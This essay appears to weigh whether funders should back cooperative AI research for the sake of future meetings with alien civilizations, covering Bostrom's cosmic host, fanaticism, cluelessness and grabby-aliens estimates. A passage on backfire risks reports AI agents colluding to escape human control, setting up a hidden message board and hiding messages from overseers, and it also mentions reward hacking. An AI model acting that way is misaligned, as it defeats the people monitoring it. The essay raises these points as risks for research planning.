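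Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni name two promising directions for technical work on conflict. One is to study how AI systems should bargain, so that systems that follow their owners' wishes do not lock in catastrophic bargaining decisions. The other is to study where preferences for conflict, such as spite, come from, because we might be able to prevent them even in an AI that does not do what its owners want. Both directions were proposed for conflict between AI systems in general, but they concern traits that might last until our civilization meets another.

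### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason for restraint that does not depend on the danger of war. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the universe at the largest scale. These could be advanced civilizations in distant regions, the operators of a computer simulation in which we live, or a god. Bostrom thinks it far from certain, and arguably unlikely, that other civilizations exist within the observable universe, but his argument does not require them because the host might be somewhere we could never reach.

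The members of such a host might share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions. They could develop these norms by dealing with each other, or by coming to want similar things as they matured. They might also predict each other's choices and adjust their own, as the players in Hofstadter's game could, even if they never communicated.

Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. The prudential reason is that the host might treat us better or worse depending on what we do. The moral reason does not depend on reward or punishment. Bostrom compares us to a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with companions who have all asked to keep the window open. A passenger strong enough to close it against their wishes may still have a moral reason to leave it open. We might also learn something from the host about right and wrong, since it probably knows far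 more than we do about other things.

Bostrom's moral reason for restraint differs from fear of war. If we knew that our AI system would win any fight with almost no losses, fear of war would give it little reason to hold back, but Bostrom's reason would be as strong as before. If the aliens we met belonged to no wider community and shared no norms with anyone, Bostrom's argument would give us little guidance, but war would still be a danger.

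The two concerns also favour somewhat different research. Bostrom wants any superintelligence we build to become a "good cosmic citizen" that is modest, cooperative and respectful of what others want. He suggests that how cooperative it is may matter more to the host than its goals. How cooperative it is might depend partly on whether it can be satisfied with a limited share of resources. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, and at slightly better odds it would take the gamble. Making AI systems easier to satisfy could therefore please a cosmic host and make war less tempting. But it means choosing an AI's preferences, which cooperative AI research does not try to do.

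Sometimes the two could conflict. Skill at bargaining can help a party press for a larger share. Bostrom warns against choosing whatever way of dividing influence seems fairest to us, such as one vote per civilization or one per unit of energy, and insisting on it regardless. He also suggests that game theory, on which much cooperative AI research relies, may be morally suspect. A funder persuaded more by Bostrom than by the fear of war might prefer work on modest goals to the project on promises between strangers. But nobody knows what the host's norms are, or whether it has any, and Bostrom's main advice is humility, which is hard to translate into specific research projects.

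### Which premises carry the most weight

The exact probability of a meeting makes only a modest difference unless it is very low. Someone certain of a meeting would value the cosmic case twice as much as someone who gives it even odds. A one-in-a-million chance would reduce that value far more, so the probability still needs checking. If AI systems run both sides, some methods become more useful, such as letting another party inspect one's code, but biological civilizations would also have to make promises and respond to threats.

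The cosmic case depends more on whether better preparation would sometimes change the outcome. Preparation would make no difference if advanced AI systems always found a deal or always fought. The examples from Alexander and Sandberg show why two civilizations would want a deal, but not how often they would fail to reach one.

The argument depends most on its last two premises, that some traits become permanent early and that research done now can improve them. A grant might have a one in a thousand chance of changing a trait that lasts until a meeting, or one in a billion, and no source here gives a reason to prefer either figure. Cook raises the worry that actions taken now may be unable to influence the far future, and relies on lock-in to answer it. Even a lasting effect could be harmful if it made our AI system better at carrying out threats. These premises also matter most in choosing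 between the funder's two AI projects. The team working on promises would have to show how its results could reach the designers of a system whose way of bargaining will last, while the team testing online markets would have to show that what it learned would still apply by then.

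## The view that the cosmic case is too speculative to guide decisions

Someone who calls the argument about aliens too speculative may mean that our chance of affecting a meeting with them is too small to matter, that we can't tell whether our effect would be good or bad, or that nobody could ever check whether the work had succeeded. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, if we learned that a meeting was almost certain, we would have more reason to think we could affect one, but we still wouldn't know whether our effect would be good.

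### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Suppose the vaccine project would certainly save ten lives, while the work on promises has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing a war between civilizations that would kill 10²⁰ people. Expected value theory multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, so it values the work on promises at 100,000 lives, although the work will almost certainly save nobody. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the work would still be worth 100 lives, ten times as many as the vaccines. An advocate can also offset any reduction in the probability by assuming a larger universe with more lives at stake.

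*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives a more extreme example. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, and expected value theory favours it even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" to mean the general principle that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better if its finite prize is large enough.

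Wilkinson defends this principle but admits that it is very counterintuitive. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, expresses the probably more common view that betting on the long shot isn't irrational, but that nobody has to give up a high probability of doing significant good for a vanishingly small chance of doing astronomically more. On this view, our funder could reasonably choose either the vaccines or the work on promises.

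*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that it is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

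Anyone who wants to avoid this ending must either refuse a trade at some point, however much larger the next prize is, or deny that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement. One way to justify refusing is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra years eventually add almost nothing. But a ceiling can make our choices depend on remote events we cannot affect. If each happy life adds less value the more happy lives there have been, the value of a vaccine may depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, or on happy lives on planets we will never reach. A funder who adopts a ceiling in order to ignore aliens might therefore still have to estimate how many happy aliens there are.

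Suffering-focused funders may find a limit on value even harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can be, because each extra year of a bad life seems no less bad than the one before.

Another option is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which was about the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and the mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. Wilkinson replies that our instincts about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

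A probability threshold would also rule out much more than the cosmic case. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers the argument that we should ignore human extinction because our chance of preventing it is negligible. According to a summary of the paper, spending $10,000 on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction from AI this century by about 1 in 10 billion, which is far below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Spending $1 billion would lower it by at least 1 in 100,000, which passes Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. A funder who rejects the cosmic case because a single grant is so unlikely to matter would have to reject many grants against disasters on Earth for the same reason.

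Kosonen responds by looking at what a group can achieve together. If an asteroid is coming and each of many missiles has a tiny chance of stopping it, firing none of them would be foolish. A reader of the *Summary* objected that a donor who cares only about results can choose only their own donation. That objection seems fair, though the donor could also give up the threshold.

In *Cosmic AI Safety*, Vinding denies that the probability is tiny. Advanced life will probably become more common as the universe ages, and Vinding lists several ways we might affect it, at least one of which could be real. But this concerns whether humanity could influence another civilization at all, while a funder needs to know the chance that a particular grant would improve the outcome. For illustration, say the chance of a meeting is one in two, the chance that something fixed early on would still matter by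 then is one in ten, and the chance that the grant would improve it is one in a billion. The combined chance is then 1 in 20 billion.

The objection from small probabilities therefore still stands after Vinding's reply, but how much it matters depends on what the funder would give up. In the funder's invented numbers, the vaccines do 13 units of good and the work on promises does 8 on near-term grounds, so the cosmic case would have to add more than 5 units to change the choice. If those units come from a one in a trillion chance of doing trillions of units of good, the funder would be giving up a likely benefit for a very unlikely one. If the work on promises already ranked first, the funder would give up nothing for that chance. Small probabilities are a good reason to let the cosmic case settle close calls rather than outweigh large and likely benefits, but they don't show that it has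 no value.

### Whether our influence would be good or bad

A tiny chance of doing good strengthens the case for cooperative AI research only if there isn't an equal or larger chance of doing harm. In a comment on Vinding's essay, Buhler argued that we inevitably influence other civilizations. For example, anything that makes human extinction less likely also makes it less likely that aliens will take our region of space, and more likely that they will meet our descendants. But Buhler doubted that we would ever find evidence robust enough to tell us whether this influence makes the future better or worse.

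Vinding agreed that we may usually have to stay close to 50/50 on such questions, but argued that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. With stakes this large, even a slight difference in the odds is enough to guide decisions. If a good influence would save 10²⁰ lives and a bad one would lose as many, a 50.0001% chance of a good influence would save 200 trillion lives on average. This reply still multiplies a tiny difference in probability by an enormous number, so it will not convince a funder who distrusts such calculations.

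Vinding also argued that considerations we haven't thought of need not cancel those we have. If they are unrelated to what we already know, our present conclusion still holds. They would return us to complete agnosticism only if they systematically favored the opposite conclusion. Research might also uncover some of them, which Vinding considers a reason to keep exploring.

A commenter replied that the coincidence argument doesn't apply to imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief, such as 50% that a coin will land heads. Some philosophers think that when evidence is very poor, a range is more reasonable than a single number. For example, we may have no good reason to put the chance of aliens keeping a promise at 30% rather than 70%. Someone who holds the whole range from 30% to 70% isn't claiming that the arguments balance exactly.

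Choosing between two very different careers can feel similar. If they were exactly equal in value, an extra dollar of pay should decide the choice. Usually it doesn't, because we have no precise way to weigh one against the other.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we should call one option better only if it comes out ahead under every reasonable way of filling in the details our evidence leaves open. Suppose research on promises would do 10 units of good if the aliens want to trade, and 10 units of harm if they would use the same methods for extortion. If one reasonable view gives trade an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, the research is worth +6 on the first view and −6 on the second, so we couldn't say whether to do it. An extra unit of benefit would raise these values to +7 and −5, and we still couldn't say.

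Vinding responded that complete agnosticism would be a coincidence even for someone with imprecise credences, though less of one for a person who had thought little about the choice. This is unconvincing because, as in the example above, a range from −6 to +6 can shift quite far in either direction and still include zero. But that only shows that agnosticism is coherent. We also need a reason to think that our range is that wide.

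DiGiovanni's argument rests on "unawareness", meaning that we have never thought of many possible consequences of our actions and have only a vague idea of others. Even "misaligned AI takes over" covers very different futures. The AI might fill space with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of what it could reach. We can't assume that the possibilities we have overlooked resemble the ones we have noticed, because we tend to notice those that interest us or make our plans look good. DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. In the example, the effect of such work on the chance that rogue AI values become permanent could be anywhere from a 2-percentage-point decrease to a 1-point increase. DiGiovanni says these figures are made up but argues that nobody has grounds for choosing a narrower range.

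If this is right, it undermines much more than the argument about aliens. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) concludes that concern for everyone our actions might affect, however distant, doesn't justify preferring any action over another. This applies to the vaccines as much as to the work on promises, since both have consequences we can't foresee. But DiGiovanni thinks we can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

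*The Train to Arbitraryland* notes that we often trust our best guess about decisions we don't fully understand, and asks at what point our understanding becomes so coarse that we should suspend judgment instead. DiGiovanni answers that we should suspend judgment when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is sensible, but it might give different results for different questions about aliens. Almost everything seems relevant to whether it would be better for humans or aliens to colonize a galaxy, but much less seems relevant to whether a meeting would involve less suffering if neither side enjoyed hurting the other.

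A funder could also set aside any effects they are clueless about and judge projects by the rest. DiGiovanni says this would arguably favour work on problems closer to the present. The cosmic case would then carry no weight, and the funder would go back to the near-term figures. But DiGiovanni (2025), in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, argues that we could be clueless about even the near-term effects of many projects meant to help animals. A near-term project still needs evidence that it does more good than harm.

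### The same premise, opposite advice

The danger from aliens can also support advice that many cooperative AI researchers would dislike. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that speeding up our own AI development may be a wise precaution against hostile alien AI. We might eventually be defenceless against such an AI without an advanced one of our own, which would give us at least a small probability of survival.

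Naudé relies partly on the Dark Forest Hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, which holds that each civilization hides because it can't be sure what others intend and because a weaker neighbour might suddenly overtake it in technology. Naudé presents this as a game in which Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal. If aliens receive one, they can reply, stay silent or destroy Earth. If they destroy Earth, its payoff is −1 and theirs is positive, because they have removed a possible future threat. Every other outcome gives both sides zero. Since aliens who receive a signal do best to strike, Earth does best not to broadcast.

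This result follows from the payoffs, under which an attacker loses nothing by attacking, no third civilization punishes it, and the two sides gain nothing from trade. If the aliens valued trade more than removing the threat, and could trust us, they would reply instead. Research on promises is meant to help in this situation. Naudé also warns that the argument may reflect human biases. AI systems shaped by different pressures might prefer to collaborate or avoid each other, and with good enough technology they might make everything they need from local materials.

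Speeding up AI seems a weak response even if the aliens are hostile. Naudé cites an estimate of around 500 million years until we encounter an expanding civilization, and ten years is one fifty-millionth of that time. Developing AI ten years sooner would hardly help our defences, but hurrying could easily leave us with a system that bargains badly or has harmful goals. A hidden civilization that already knew about us might strike much sooner, though ten years would probably matter little against one whose technology was millions of years ahead of ours.

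Naudé's argument still shows that possible danger from aliens favours cooperative AI research only if the two sides could make a deal but might fail to without that research.

### How research on cooperation could backfire

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to work out when a project is likely to help despite this much uncertainty. A memo by DiGiovanni, *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, distinguishes two conditions that must both hold. Outcome robustness means that moving some target in a given direction would make the world better. Implementation robustness means that the project would move the target that way without causing other changes that outweigh the benefit.

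For instance, DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear even whether it would be better for humans to colonize space than for a misaligned AI to do so, partly because we don't know how either would interact with alien civilizations. Besides this doubt about the outcome, there is a doubt about implementation. Even if human control would be better, work on AI safety might make companies complacent and so raise the risk of losing that control.

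Work on believable promises faces both doubts. The outcome might be bad because a civilization that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. The implementation might fail if designers misunderstood the research or used only part of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has the same concern about its own work. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it began drafting policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off. It also studied when promoting these improvements might undermine them. For 2026, it planned to identify the conditions under which its work could go ahead safely. If one of the groups most committed to reducing s-risks is still working out when its own work is safe, other funders should not assume that every project in the field has positive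 cosmic value.

AI systems could also use better methods of cooperation against people, which is a much more immediate danger. The work on promises is meant for strangers, but two AI systems from rival companies would face nearly the same problem if they wanted to escape human control, because each would have to trust the other not to report the plan. They could avoid that risk if they could inspect each other's code and bind themselves to a deal. This research could remove the distrust that helps people use one AI system to monitor another.

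AI agents have already set up a hidden message board during a test of their hacking ability, and language models have become better at hiding messages from an overseer. Neither finding shows that two AI systems can make a binding agreement against people, but even a small chance that the research would enable one could change the funder's decision. Suppose the work on promises does 8 units of good in the near term and 4 at a meeting with aliens. If it also has a 1% chance of enabling collusion that does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 units, which reduces the project's value from 12 units to 2.

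The risk of collusion is a reason to treat some projects differently from others, rather than to dismiss the cosmic case alone, because it threatens the near-term case too. General methods for making commitments could make threats, trade and collusion easier, and nobody has a good way to weigh these effects against each other. That uncertainty may be enough to defeat the cosmic case for such methods. Work to prevent spite, a willingness to accept losses just to hurt others, seems safer. It is harder to see how a less spiteful AI system would make a meeting with aliens worse, although DiGiovanni's argument implies that our failure to think of a way is only weak evidence that none exists.

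### Work that nobody can check

If the funder chooses one of the safer projects, and it is meant to help when humans meet an alien civilization, nobody involved will live to see whether it does. We make many decisions without learning the result, but we can usually learn from similar cases. People who write wills never find out what their heirs do with the money, but their lawyers have seen other families fall out over badly written wills. The funder has no similar cases to learn from, because nobody has seen civilizations from different planets negotiate.

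DiGiovanni argues that we can trust intuition when we understand how an action produces its effects and have evidence of consistent success in similar situations. We have neither that understanding nor that evidence for meetings between civilizations, so researchers might become attached to ideas that are elegant or interesting but wrong.

Researchers on near-term problems can test their ideas directly, as Vaid did with warnings between AI agents. Research motivated by s-risks can also be tested this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover that training an AI model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious much more generally, and led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model learns from such training. Anthropic found the technique effective at preventing both reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored,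 and the wider misbehaviour that can result. The Center has also tested whether AI systems become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Such experiments can teach us about present AI systems whether or not anyone ever meets aliens.

Researchers can check parts of the more theoretical work too. A mathematician can prove that a bargaining method leaves neither side worse off under stated assumptions. An experimenter can ask AI systems from competing companies to negotiate without a common set of rules and record how often they reach a deal. Such tests could expose a bad method, but success would be weaker evidence that a method would work with aliens, because competing companies train their systems on much of the same human writing.

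DiGiovanni suggests another indirect check. Researchers could test forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often new discoveries have overturned earlier conclusions, and see which methods hold up as such reversals become more common. This could help a funder decide how far to trust arguments about the distant future, though it would never show whether a particular grant had worked.

The lack of feedback weakens the cosmic case but doesn't defeat it, because a method can work even if its inventor never finds out. It matters most for projects that would be useful only in a meeting with aliens, because mistakes in them could go unnoticed unless later AI systems reviewed the work. It matters much less for a study of spite that would be worth funding for its effects on Earth. A funder could therefore ask a team working on promises to name a result that would show, within a few years,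 that its method doesn't work.

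## How likely a meeting is, and how far off

Two expanding civilizations can meet only if they start close enough together. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away so fast that our descendants could reach only about 4.5% of the volume we can observe today, according to Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. They might also meet a civilization that started outside that volume and came toward them. Nobody has detected an alien civilization, so estimates have to rely on when we appeared, what kind of star we orbit, and how empty the sky looks.

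### Why humanity looks early

Hanson and colleagues begin by asking why we appeared so early. We arrived 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, but stars will shine for trillions of years to come. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, last roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these stars can support life, most of the time in which civilizations could evolve is still ahead.

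The puzzle gets worse if evolution has to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would take far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is therefore a million (10⁶) times as likely to produce a civilization as one habitable for 5 billion. Cancer develops according to the same formula, since a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

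Earth's history gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. When a planet completes them all against the odds, each step takes about the same time on average, and about that much habitable time is left at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left. Dividing the period into stretches of 1.1 billion years gives about five, or four steps plus the remaining time. But life first appeared within about 0.4 billion years, and stretches of that length would imply 12 or 13 steps. Hanson and colleagues use a middle estimate of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after us, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

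### How expanding civilizations would set a deadline

Their explanation is that once an expanding civilization takes over a region, no independent civilization can arise there. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds it empty, as we do, must have appeared before then. Compared with the other civilizations that appear before then, we are not early.

The model has three parameters: how often expanding civilizations arise, how fast they spread, and the power *n* in the formula above. Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from Earth's history. They estimate how often these civilizations arise by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. They argue that this works even if our descendants never expand, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you could jump there, even if you never jumped.

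Hanson and colleagues infer that alien civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light, because we see no sign of them in the sky. If they spread slowly, light from their territory would reach us long before they did, and we would probably see enormous altered regions, many of which would look larger than the full Moon. Few young civilizations would see one coming at close to the speed of light, because it would arrive soon after its light did.

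With these three estimates, expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants, if they expand, would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues also give figures for two particular scenarios:

| Chance that a meeting has happened | Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | Three quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 |
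|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

These dates assume that expanding civilizations exist. The model's main evidence for that is how early in the universe's history we seem to have appeared, so another explanation for our early appearance would remove much of the reason to expect a meeting.

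### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

How much we can learn from our date depends on how we should treat the fact that we exist, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers. This favours universes that contain more observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from the actual observers in a chosen group, called the reference class. This favours universes in which a larger share of that group is like us.

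Suppose the universe is either sparse or crowded, and we think each equally likely before considering our own situation. The sparse universe contains one civilization, which resembles ours. The crowded one contains 100, of which 10 resemble ours and 90 appear much later around red dwarfs. Each civilization has the same number of people.

| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations like ours | 1 | 10 |
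| All civilizations | 1 | 100 |
| Weight under SIA | 1 | 10 |
| Weight under SSA | 1 | 10/100 = 0.1 |

The two people agree about all the facts, but the chance that the universe is crowded rises from 50% to 10/11 (about 91%) under SIA and falls to 0.1/1.1 (about 9%) under SSA.

Both rules have problems. SIA can make someone almost certain of a crowded universe without any astronomical evidence, merely because crowded universes contain more people. SSA depends on the choice of reference class, and nobody knows how to choose one. For example, if we compare ourselves only with civilizations that appear around yellow stars at about our date, everyone in the group is like us in both universes, and the chance stays at 50%.

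### How the rules divide Cook's results

Cook extended the model by adding separate parameters for rare starting conditions that a planet either has or lacks, and for steps in evolution that take time but are not especially unlikely. Cook ran the model with optimistic, middle and pessimistic assumptions about how easily civilizations arise. The middle set starts with about an even chance of fewer than one civilization in a volume the size of the observable universe. Cook then took into account when we appeared in Earth's history and the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. These are the resulting chances that we are alone in the observable universe:

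| Rule | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, compared with civilizations at our stage | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, compared with all observers, including those in expanding civilizations | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The SIA figure rises to 0.2% in a version where expanding civilizations use some of their resources to simulate their own past. The choice between the rules therefore matters far more than the assumptions about biology.

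For a funder, though, the choice of rule can change the value of the cosmic case by a factor of about 20 at most, because even the most pessimistic figure leaves a 5% chance that we are not alone, and no chance can exceed 100%. A funder who gave SIA and the 85% figure equal weight would put the chance that we are not alone at about 57%. The chance that two expanding civilizations meet is lower, because the others might be out of reach and our own civilization might never expand.

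SIA makes the last of these more worrying. Expanding civilizations leave less room for civilizations like ours to appear, so SIA favours universes where few civilizations ever expand. In one modelled universe that fits the evidence especially well, Cook found about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, but only 2.5% of civilizations like ours became one. If that applies to us, aliens almost certainly exist, but we will probably never send anyone to meet them. Cook accepts that this result disappears when the model includes simulated people like us. But in that case we are probably in a simulation ourselves, and a short-lived simulation would end before any meeting in the distant future could happen.

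The two models differ much less on timing. Cook expects that if our descendants ever observe another expanding civilization, it will most likely be hundreds of millions of years from now. Contact within 1,000 years is very unlikely even under SIA. Asked for the highest reasonable figure, Cook combined SIA with the optimistic assumptions, supposed that the aliens were hiding, and got about a 1 in 400,000 chance that an expanding civilization would reach us in that time. Anything we do for the sake of a meeting would therefore have to last a very long time, which is why Cook relies on lock-in.

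### Whether a deadline really explains our date

Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA, so Cook's SSA results contradict theirs. Cook traces the disagreement to a change of reference class in their argument. To estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, we have to compare ourselves with life on planets that last about as long as Earth. But to show that we are early, Hanson and colleagues compare us with all advanced life, including life on planets that last for trillions of years. If we use the wider comparison throughout, our date is evidence against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets that made us look early.

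Hanson responded in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Cook then conceded that there are other reasons to expect several hard steps, such as how difficult the individual steps look, and called the original assumptions about them naive. But Cook still thought it was a mistake to mix the two comparisons, and added a simplified calculation. In that calculation, a scenario with about 5,200 expanding civilizations by 20 billion years after the Big Bang produced a deadline, but it fitted the evidence about 10,000 times less well than a similar scenario that would probably have produced none.

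Kipping (2025), an astronomer working separately, reached a similar result in *Solar Hegemony*. He tried to explain both our early date and the fact that we orbit a yellow star, although more than three quarters of stars are red dwarfs. The hypothesis that small stars never produce observers fitted these two facts about 1,600 times better than luck did. Kipping also tested the hypothesis that no new observers can appear anywhere after a certain date, which expanding civilizations might cause. His figures imply that this fitted the facts about 70 times worse than the small-star hypothesis, because a deadline can explain our early date but not why we orbit a yellow star.

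Kipping's comparison works like SSA, since it favours hypotheses that make us typical. SIA, by contrast, is much the same as starting with a strong preference for a universe where every kind of star has inhabitants, because that universe would contain far more observers. Kipping calls extreme versions of this preference dogmatic, since almost no observation could overturn them. That is a fair objection to SIA, but it does not settle which group SSA should use.

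### Estimates that use neither rule

We can also use what scientists know about planets and life to estimate the chance that other civilizations exist, without treating our own existence as special evidence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) does this to answer the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no sign of anyone else when there are so many stars.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" argues that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses. Suppose a star produces a civilization only if nine conditions hold, and the probability of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for each, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if we let each probability vary across its whole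 range, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few low values are enough to make civilizations very rare.

The uncertainty is far wider than in this example, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues found a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even before they considered that we have detected no aliens. Afterward the chance was between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations they used. The failure to pick up radio signals from nearby stars raised it by only a few percentage points. The highest figure came from the observation that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, which is strong evidence only if civilizations that could settle it usually would.

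These results leave a 15% to 61% chance that we are not alone, which falls between Cook's SSA and SIA figures for most sets of assumptions. Cook's middle assumptions resemble those of Sandberg and colleagues, so the two estimates are not fully independent. In a reply quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Ord still thinks we are probably alone in the part of the universe we could ever affect.

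Newer estimates mostly concern our own galaxy. *Alien civilizations may be far rarer than hoped study suggests* (Schreiber, 2025) reports a calculation by Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer of the Austrian Academy of Sciences that our closest technological neighbour in the galaxy may be about 33,000 light years away. That civilization would need to have lasted at least 280,000 years to exist at the same time as us. But a civilization that old and spreading at half the speed of light could have reached Earth long ago. If it exists, it has probably not expanded as Hanson and colleagues describe, so we can infer little from it about a meeting.

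Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled how life arises and develops on habitable planets and how far away we could detect it. They found that if Earth's history is typical, we should expect no contact so far. Sandberg and colleagues also consider the silence unsurprising. However, it could be explained equally well by civilizations being rare or by their being common but undetectable.

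### Acting as if others exist

Cook prefers to ask how much weight each possible universe should get in our decisions, which avoids choosing between SIA and SSA. The reasoning is similar to that in Hofstadter's game, where a player treats their own choice as a guide to what similar players will do. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of us who face the same decision and will make the same choice. We should then give more weight to universes where more copies are choosing and where each choice has larger effects.

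How we measure our influence depends on our values. A total utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare, so Cook assumes that their influence grows with the amount of space their descendants control. An average utilitarian cares about the average welfare of everyone who exists, so their influence depends on the share of occupied space their descendants control.

If a civilization in the sparse universe, where it has no neighbours, could reach ten regions of space, and each civilization in the crowded universe could reach only four before running into others, a total utilitarian would give the sparse universe a weight of 1 × 10 = 10 and the crowded one 10 × 4 = 40. That puts 80% of the weight on having neighbours. For an average utilitarian, what matters is the share of occupied space that our civilization and its copies control. Our single civilization controls all of it in the sparse universe,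 while the ten copies of our civilization in the crowded one together control a tenth. The weights are therefore 1 and 0.1, as under SSA, and only about 9% goes to having neighbours.

Cook's full model gives the same split. A total utilitarian should act as if the chance of being alone were about 0.2%, and an average utilitarian as if it were 70% to 94%. These numbers are guides to action, not beliefs about what exists, so two people who agree on every probability could still plan for different universes because they value different things.

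Conflict can reverse the total utilitarian's result, as in Cook's toy model of war, and trade can reverse the average utilitarian's. Suppose a neighbour would accept half a unit of resources for something that our descendants would need a whole unit to make. More neighbours would mean more chances for such trades, so our descendants could achieve more in a crowded universe. If the gains are large enough, the average utilitarian should act as if neighbours exist.

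A funder needs some idea of how well cooperative AI research works before deciding how much weight to give crowded universes, because the research is meant to change how much civilizations fight and trade. If it would make profitable deals much more common, the case for planning around alien neighbours is stronger, even for someone who thinks we are probably alone.

### Who would take the space we left

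If other civilizations are close enough to meet, they are also close enough to take the space that our descendants never settle. A later part of Maxime Riché's series *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* draws on Cook's model for a total utilitarian and estimates that others would eventually get at least 84% of what our civilization would have held. A more cautious estimate, based on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, is 64%.

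The 84% is an average over possible universes, not the chance that aliens exist. Each universe is weighted by how much our choices and our copies' choices matter in it. Someone who counts only what our own civilization causes should give the most weight to universes where we are alone and have the most space to fill. Riché finds that, for that person, the claim that other civilizations would take most of our space is mostly wrong.

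Riché also gives reasons the estimate could be too low or too high. Earth will remain habitable for another one or two billion years, so another species might build a civilization here if humans died out. But if others arrived later than we would have, some of the stars would have burned out and their energy would be lost.

In a comment that the series also quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that someone could reasonably put the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at 90%. MacAskill and Ord both work on how to improve the very long-term future, but they lean in opposite directions on whether we have alien neighbours. A higher chance of alien settlement makes the vaccine project's cosmic benefit smaller.

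### Civilizations we would not notice

All the estimates of a distant first meeting assume that aliens have not already reached us. Magnus Vinding questions this by describing "quiet expansionists", civilizations that spread widely without visibly changing the regions they control. They let new life develop there but stop it from rivalling them. They might keep quiet to hide from enemies, to study younger civilizations, or to avoid internal conflict.

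A single faction could break the silence by expanding visibly, but Vinding replies that a much larger quiet majority could restrain it, in the way that a few rebels seldom win independence from a large country. SIA also favours this picture over Hanson and colleagues' model, because civilizations like ours can keep appearing inside quiet territory. Vinding presents the idea only as a possibility that deserves more attention, and any estimate of its probability would depend on motives we know nothing about.

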